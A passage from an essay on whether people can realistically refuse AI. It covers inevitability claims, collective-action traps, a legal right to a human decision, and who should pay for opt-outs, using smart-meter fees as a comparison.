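There is little direct evidence on this question. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. Someone could say that and still think a law or a strike could stop it, so the answer measures personal helplessness more than a belief that AI is inevitable.

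*Would I regret being different?* (2025) reports an online experiment in which choosing AI made people feel more regret, but less so when the researchers described using AI as the norm. Colleagues' and supervisors' examples had similar effects. The paper also cites a 2018 study in which seeing others use an algorithm did more to encourage people to use it than learning how accurate it was. These findings concern what others do now, not the belief that nobody can prevent AI's spread, though believing that most people already use AI probably strengthens that belief.

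The closest test of how certainty affects attitudes concerned speed limits. In 2012 the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons reported that people who read that a lower limit was definitely coming viewed it more favourably than a comparison group, while those who read that it would probably come, but might not, viewed it less favourably. If people react to AI in the same way, calling it inevitable will reconcile those who fully believe the claim and annoy those who still see a way out. However, a job matters more than a speed limit, and the study measured attitudes, not behaviour.

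Critics of the claim that AI is inevitable think it persuades enough people to be worth resisting. Britt Paris, who studies the politics of internet infrastructure, argues in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* (Paris, 2026) that promoters of railways, oil and the early web made the same promise of benefits that are always about to arrive. If AI were inevitable, she suggests, companies would not need to push it so hard. Kane, writing for the research institute Data & Society, says the message has made people join in for fear of being left behind, with little idea of where it will take them. She points to rideshare drivers in California who are organising against self-driving cars as evidence that people can still push back.

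Paris concludes that "AI's ubiquity is not inevitable if enough of us don't engage". This is the tipping-point model, but she gives no data on how many people would be enough. She also describes AI as a product that barely works, which is hard to reconcile with the Swedish screening trial, where AI helped radiologists find more cancers, or with the Philippine interviews that got more applicants hired.

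The main reply to the critics is that many people adopt AI because it is useful to them. A woman who uses a translation app to talk to her mother-in-law does not care whether her colleagues have it. People also ignore AI when they see no use for it, however often they hear that it is the future. In the Italian survey *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, 31.9% of those who had chosen not to use chatbots said they had no interest in ever doing so. Among people who did not know how to use one, 70.2% said that help in understanding and using it might change their minds, which suggests that they needed instruction rather than persuasion.

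The reply is right about translation but much less convincing about cover letters. Cui and colleagues found that access to the letter-writing button raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, although that estimate was fragile. They found no change in how many jobs employers filled, as one would expect if the button mostly helped workers get ahead of each other. It was useful to each worker but perhaps not to workers as a group. To tell cases like translation from cases like cover letters, a researcher has to ask people whether they would want the tool if nobody else had it.

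### Paying for everyone to leave

Economists have asked students nearly the same question about social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes products whose users would prefer that they didn't exist. The policy paper *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the results in dollars.

Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it to those who had said they would accept it. They then asked how much the students would want if other students at their university were also being asked to leave, and finally how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone taking part at their university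 to leave, themselves included.

| What the average user wanted for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | To receive $55 | To receive $47 |
| To leave while others were also asked to | To receive $39 | To receive $37 |
| For everyone taking part to leave | To pay $24 | To pay $6 |

The average user wanted $55 to quit TikTok while others stayed on it, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. A company that looked only at the first figure would conclude that its users valued the service highly. Including students who did not use the apps raised the average willingness to pay to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Those students gained nothing from the apps and still felt worse off because others used them.

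Among users who wished the apps didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% named as their main motive for using Instagram and 40% for TikTok. But more than half of Instagram's users still put a positive value on it in the last question. Only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without a maps app, which the researchers included as a comparison.

College students are unusually exposed to each other's social lives, so the amounts probably differ in other groups, and they are not estimates for AI. The experiment does show that people can pay to keep something and also pay to abolish it without contradicting themselves. Some uses of AI look like maps, but others look more like Instagram, such as writing essays that a teacher marks against each other or letters to an employer who will choose one person. A good way to test this would be to ask applicants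 what they would pay for everyone, including themselves, to give up AI.

### When people refuse together

In the trap, a person's payoff falls from 8 to 2 if they stop using AI alone, but rises from 8 to 10 if the whole group stops together. The group needs more than half its members to stop at once, and nobody wants to go first.

One solution is a promise that takes effect only when enough others have made it. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents not to buy their child a smartphone until the end of eighth grade, when pupils are about 14. The pledge takes effect once ten families in the same school year have signed, so no family has to start alone. A group that small can work because a child mostly fears being the only one among her friends without a phone. The 212,000 workers in Galdin and Silbert's data live all over the world, have never met and compete for the same jobs,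 so a promise between them would be almost impossible to organise or check.

The other solution is for someone with authority over the whole group to decide, as when New York City restricted chatbots in its schools. The Netherlands shows that this can work even after a technology has spread almost everywhere.

By 2006 nearly all Dutch municipalities used electronic voting machines, some since the 1990s. Amsterdam, one of the last places with paper ballots, switched that year. Residents who distrusted the machines could not ask for a paper ballot, and the change could reasonably have seemed final. Rop Gonggrijp, an Amsterdam computer expert, helped start a campaign called "We do not trust voting computers". In October 2006 the group showed on national television that someone who had a few minutes alone with the most common machine could change its software and alter the count. The group also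 picked up radio signals from the machine that might reveal a person's vote to someone nearby.

The Dutch government withdrew one type of voting machine just before the November 2006 election. A commission concluded in 2007 that voting should leave a paper record, and in 2008 ministers decided to return to paper ballots, which voters still fill in with a red pencil.

Several things made this easier than most refusals of AI would be. One government could decide for every voter. Paper voting needed only printed ballots and people to count them, so restoring it was quicker than undoing fifteen years of lessons built around laptops would be. The campaigners could point to a fault in the machines that anyone could understand, and secrecy and an honest count matter more in voting than speed. Nobody lost an advantage by giving up the machines, since voters in one country do not compete with voters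 in another to have their ballots counted first.

A company that gives up AI in hiring has no such protection. If only one recruiter stops using screening software, her rivals still answer applicants faster, and she has to read the extra applications that AI has made easy to send. A rule against screening software for all employers would take away the rivals' advantage, but she would still have 63 letters to read, up from 29.

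## Should people have a right to refuse AI, and who should pay for it?

If a law required every employer to have a person read job applications, someone would have to read those 63 letters and someone would have to pay for it. Like a patient's right to refuse AI diagnosis, a right to a human decision is partly a claim on other people's work. Supporters therefore have to show that the reasons for avoiding AI justify asking others to do that work.

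### Being heard by a person

New York City once cut off John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing. He and others sued, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court sided with them. Teaching slides from Columbia University on challenging computer decisions include the case because the Court treated the chance to be heard as the basic requirement of a fair procedure. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

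1. Someone who faces a serious decision has an interest in putting her own case, even if she loses.
2. Nobody has heard her case unless they could understand an unexpected fact and change the decision because of it.
3. A program that only processes the answers on a form cannot do this.
4. She is therefore entitled to a decision by a person.

The third step is weaker than it used to be, because a chatbot can now take in a rambling explanation and respond to it. A defender then has to say that a person's understanding matters in itself. Solove and Matsumi (2024) come close to this, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be. They also think automation favours whatever an organisation can count, which changes the decision. For example, the program had no box for recording that Marta, the invented Polish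 seamstress, had nursed her mother for six years.

### Conscience and freedom of thought

*Il diritto di rifiutare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Da Ros, 2025), the Italian text of *The Right to Refuse AI*, makes a different argument, which begins with a right *to* AI. Some legal scholars think people should be able to demand services that AI has improved, as part of a right to share in scientific progress. Da Ros finds a hint of this idea in a 2018 case in which an Ontario judge criticised a lawyer's bill for research because AI would have shortened the work.

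If clients and patients have a right to AI-assisted services, professionals have a duty to use AI. New duties can conflict with people's consciences, and Italian law already lets conscientious objectors refuse to take part in military service, abortions and animal experiments. Objections to AI can be based on the environment, human dignity and freedom of thought, which the constitution protects. Da Ros concludes that the law should also let people refuse AI, to balance the right to have it.

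Da Ros cites an estimate that one query to GPT-4o uses 0.43 watt-hours. At that rate, someone who gives up ten queries a day for environmental reasons saves very little, about 1.6 kilowatt-hours a year. But a conscientious objector to AI can argue that refusal doesn't need a measurable effect to be justified, just as we don't ask pacifists to prove that their refusal to fight shortened a war.

Arguments from conscience mostly protect people who would have to operate AI, not people it assesses. On freedom of thought, Da Ros quotes a woman who told the BBC that when people hand simple tasks to a chatbot, "It's doing the thinking for you". This is a good reason not to make an employee write with one, but a poor reason to exempt Ruth, the baker, from credit scoring, because the bank's program does not interfere with how she thinks.

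Italian doctors may already refuse work that conflicts with their conscience, unless the refusal would cause serious and immediate harm. Da Ros says that a patient whose doctor refuses AI loses nothing essential, because the ordinary methods still work. That is doubtful for mammograms, since AI helped to find more cancers in the Swedish screening trial. Refusal could also limit access to AI, as it has with abortion in Italy, where about six in ten gynaecologists have registered as objectors and some women have to travel to find one who has not. If many radiologists refused AI, patients who wanted it might have to travel too. Ploug and Holm defend a patient's right to refuse AI, which avoids this problem because patients choose only for themselves.

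### Errors that the person cannot detect

One argument for a right to refuse is that people appeal only when they suspect a mistake. Someone who can avoid the program in advance does not have to find its mistakes, so the right protects people who would not know to appeal.

Human officials also make mistakes that nobody notices, so the argument depends on a reason to distrust programs in particular. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers one. A program learns its rule from past cases, and changing a few of those cases can produce a rule that fails different people. Suppose two lending programs each judge 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly, and both misjudge the same 40 people. Each also misjudges 60 people whom the other judges correctly, so even though both programs are 90% accurate, 120 applicants get a loan or a refusal depending on which one the bank bought.

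The paper concludes that when a mistake could seriously harm someone, an organisation should not presume that its rule suits her. It should consider how far the rule reflects her circumstances, how uncertain the result is and how much harm an error would do. She does not have to prove an error first. The paper does not oppose all such rules, and an organisation could respect this right by sending only the doubtful cases to a person. Ferrara also recommends that programs abstain when their results are uncertain. The argument supports extra care in doubtful cases with high stakes, which is much narrower than a right to refuse for anyone who dislikes AI.

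### Huq's case against the right

The most thorough opposing argument is in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) by Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Huq considers state decisions, such as those on welfare and bail. He thinks a right to "some" human involvement would be empty, because people choose the data and goals of every program. He therefore takes the right to mean that a person judges the case after the program has classified someone. This is human review, so some of his objections do not apply to a human alternative, where a person decides instead of the program.

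Huq starts with the case that troubles him most. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing help until one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that this was bad but asks what would happen if everyone in her position could call on an official.

He answers that mistakes would probably increase. Programs often predict better than people, and several studies found that probation officers' risk predictions became less accurate when they overrode a scoring tool. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple scoring system, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too.

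Review can do harm. Suppose 1,000 people appeal after a program refuses them, and the reviewers get 80% of the cases right.

| | Accurate program | Bad program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals before review | 50 | 850 |
| Wrong refusals that reviewers correct | 40 | 680 |
| Right refusals that reviewers overturn | 190 | 30 |
| Mistakes after review | 200 | 200 |

Both programs end up with 200 mistakes, because the reviewers are wrong one time in five whatever the program decided. That is more mistakes than the accurate program made on its own and far fewer than the bad one made. The bad program has the error rate that Michigan's unemployment agency found in its automated fraud cases. Reviewers this accurate reduce mistakes whenever the program has wrongly refused more than one in five of the people who appeal.

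Huq also doubts that the right people would appeal, because wealth and education probably predict appeals better than having a good case does. An article in Psyche gives the hypothetical example of mostly wealthy parents contesting their children's deservedly low grades. If fallible reviewers raise some of those grades, grading becomes less accurate and less fair. In welfare, a reviewer who wrongly overturns a denial of benefits may spend money that a needier claimant could have had.

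Huq also denies that a human decision always shows more respect for a person's dignity. A claimant may find it less humiliating to fill in a form than to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who takes a dislike to her. He suspects that much of the demand for a human is "an aesthetic preference" that a later generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees that people might eventually call for AI to make government decisions.

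Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The decision would come from a program that does not rely on flawed data and meets common standards of performance. He would not let programs make moral judgements or assess anything that nobody can measure properly, such as how much a teacher contributes to her pupils' progress.

### What the objections leave standing

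If a court stopped holding hearings and showed that its judges now made fewer mistakes, a defendant could accept the figures and still complain that nobody had listened to her. Higher average accuracy would address a complaint about results, but hers is about how officials treated her. This argument has limits, because it assumes that the official listens. The Polish clerks nearly always left the program's result alone and seldom gave jobseekers more than a conversation.

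Huq's point about humiliation is a good reason not to force everyone to see an official, but a weak reason to deny people the choice. A claimant who fears a hostile official could pick the program, and one who wants to explain herself could pick the official. Some of the Philippine applicants may have chosen the AI interviewer because they feared a prejudiced recruiter. If a later generation does prefer machines, few people will use the right to refuse them, although providers will still have to keep some trained staff.

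One of Huq's own examples suggests that a human decision matters most when the state accuses someone of wrongdoing. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can sensibly bet that it is blue now, but a friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence. If the screen was not blue after all, the owner would not be surprised, but the friend would worry about her eyesight. Statistics like the owner's are fine for predictions. Huq accepts that they may not be enough to blame someone for a past act, but he thinks most of the state's programs only predict. Programs that accuse people of benefit fraud are an exception, and the case for a human decision there seems strong even before counting the errors.

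He also argues that reviewing single cases distracts agencies from fixing the program. CISAC's *Challenging the Machine*, from a security research centre at Stanford University, replies that one person's challenge can reveal an error that affects many others, and can save the agency money. Catherine Taylor could show that her own record was wrong, but she could hardly have shown that the whole system was badly calibrated, because that takes data on thousands of other people. Audits can supply that data, but New York City's enforcement of its hiring audits shows how little a weak regulator may find.

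The remaining concern is that people who refuse AI may harm themselves or others. A woman who declines AI screening can accept a risk to her own health, but she can't accept one on behalf of patients who get less of a radiologist's time because of her choice. This harm to others is the best remaining objection to a broad right to refuse, and how serious it is depends on how much refusal costs and who pays.

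### What happened to people who refused smart meters

Electricity suppliers have already had this argument about smart meters, which send in readings automatically. Smart meters don't need AI, but refusing one raises the same problem, because a person then has to do what a machine does for other customers.

According to Newsday, the Long Island Power Authority in New York had fitted smart meters for 98% of its 1.1 million customers when its trustees approved a charge for refusing one. Customers would pay $11.40 a month, up from the $9.19 first proposed. About 5,000 customers had formally refused. The authority also decided to charge 14,700 others who had not replied when its contractor tried to reach them, so about three-quarters of the people due to pay had never refused a meter. Newsday's *Monthly meter readings, bills irk opt-out LIPA customers* describes one woman whose first bill still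 used an estimated reading and overcharged her by nearly $4.

Electricity customers in Maine can still refuse a smart meter, but the monthly charge for doing so has risen from $12 when the scheme began in 2011. Central Maine Power's *Smart Meters* lists the charge since July 2025 as $19.63, plus $40 to enrol, or about $276 in the first year. The company reads these customers' meters only every other month and estimates their usage in the months between unless they send in their own readings.

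Other suppliers are at different stages:

- EWEB's *Customer Options*, from a utility in Oregon, said that manual readings were free but that it planned fees for 2026, including $150 to enrol.
- NB Power's *Meter Choice*, from the Canadian province of New Brunswick, announced a charge of $4.65 a month from September 2026, by which time more than 95% of customers had smart meters. When an old meter wears out, NB Power installs a smart one with its communications switched off.
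- France's energy regulator approved a charge from August 2025 for the two million households without a smart meter, according to The Connexion's *Two million households in France set to be charged extra energy fee*.
- Customers in much of Australia can no longer refuse at all, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Why smart meters?*

The price also depends on how the supplier designs the alternative. Alliant Energy, an American utility, charges nothing for a smart meter that transmits only one reading a month. Customers who want no transmission pay $4.06 a month and have their meters read twice a year. AI providers could offer similar choices. A patient who worries about where her recording goes might accept an AI scribe that keeps no audio, which would cost the clinic much less than having the doctor type the notes.

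### The refuser, the provider or the public

Suppliers say that people who refuse smart meters cause extra costs and should pay them. The French charge, for example, covers technicians' visits and the upkeep of two computer systems. Charging refusers is reasonable if the smart meter is the normal service. But a few years earlier the technician's visit was the normal service, and everyone paid for it through their bills. The supplier changed the default and began charging extra for the old service, though the refusers had not asked for anything new.

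Charging people to refuse AI also makes refusal depend on income. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the way elites escape automated systems that everyone else has to accept, for example by hiring premium human lawyers. If Ruth's bank charges £150 for an underwriter, a prosperous baker can afford to refuse AI but a struggling one can't. Fees may also fail to fund the human option, since a staffed phone line can have so few callers that no fee covers its cost.

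The provider can instead spread the cost over all its customers. If all 19,700 Long Islanders paid $11.40 a month, the total would be about $2.7 million a year, or about 20 cents a month for each of the 1.1 million customers. A free option would attract more people, but even if one customer in ten took it and each cost as much to serve as now, everyone's bill would rise by $1.14 a month. Spreading the cost may be harder for AI decisions, because an hour of an underwriter's time costs more than reading a meter.

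Taxpayers already pay for the option of dealing with a person in government offices, and the dispute there is over how many staff to keep. They have less reason to pay for that option at a private bank. If Parliament wanted borrowers to have it, it could require all lenders to offer it, so that none lost business to a rival that was cheaper because it didn't.

Spreading the cost seems right for services people cannot do without, such as benefits, electricity and basic health care. It also seems right when a customer avoids a program because it works badly for her, as speech recognition may for someone with a strong accent, since the fault is the provider's. For an ordinary purchase with several sellers, a fee is defensible if it is no higher than the extra cost and poorer customers pay less, as they may in Maine. Ruth's £150 might meet those conditions, but the extra percentage point on her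 interest rate would not unless the bank could show what it was for.

### Which remedy gives people a realistic refusal

A general right to refuse is not the only remedy. The table compares five narrower ones against the four conditions of a realistic refusal.

| Remedy | Knowledge | Human alternative | Bearable cost | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to contest a decision | Only if notice comes with it | No, the program decides first | Yes, if appeals are free and quick | Not tested, since nobody has refused |
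| Duty to keep a human channel | Only if the provider advertises it | Yes for contact, not always for the decision | Depends on fees and queues | Needs a separate rule |
| Opt-in by default | Yes | Only if "no" leads to an equal service | Yes, if the same condition holds | Needs a separate rule |
| Collective decision | Members do not need it | Yes, for everyone | The group shares it | Yes, inside the group |
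| Well-calibrated program | No | No | No refusal to pay for | No refusal to penalise |

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) make the main case for a right to contest decisions, which they want in addition to checks on whole systems. They classify possible forms of this right by whether the law sets precise rules or a general standard to be interpreted later, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also defines what counts as a wrong result. The GDPR is close to a general standard, since it lets people contest a decision but doesn't specify how.

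American credit card law is much more precise. A cardholder who disputes a charge in time does not have to pay that amount during the bank's investigation, which it must finish by a deadline. A similar rule for benefits would keep the money coming until a person had reviewed the case, which would help an innocent claimant more than an appeal that takes months.

A duty to keep a human channel suits essential services, and Spain's customer-service law is the clearest model. But to protect people who object to AI decisions, both such a law and the rights to an offline life would have to guarantee that a human decides the case as well as answers the phone.

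An opt-in mainly helps by making people aware of an AI program, because they cannot agree to it without hearing of it. Its value depends on what happens to those who refuse. An Illinois job applicant who withholds consent to AI analysis of her video may lose the job, whereas a patient who declines an AI scribe still gets her appointment. In hiring, an opt-in therefore also needs rules that guarantee another form of assessment and stop employers from penalizing applicants who refuse.

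Collective decisions address what Huq sees as a basic weakness of individual rights, that scattered people rarely have the power to enforce them. A union can bargain over how its members use AI, and Paris points to workers' collectives that guide technology themselves. Because no member of the group stands out, nobody can draw an adverse inference about any one of them. But the people who wanted the AI lose it, and the group can choose badly. After residents of Flint, Michigan, pressed the city in 2018 to drop a program that was good at locating dangerous water pipes, the people who took over choosing where to dig found those pipes far less often.

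*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* suggests a less drastic form of collective power, a right for affected groups to contest an AI system. Flint's residents could have kept the program and used this right to ask why crews were digging on one street and not another.
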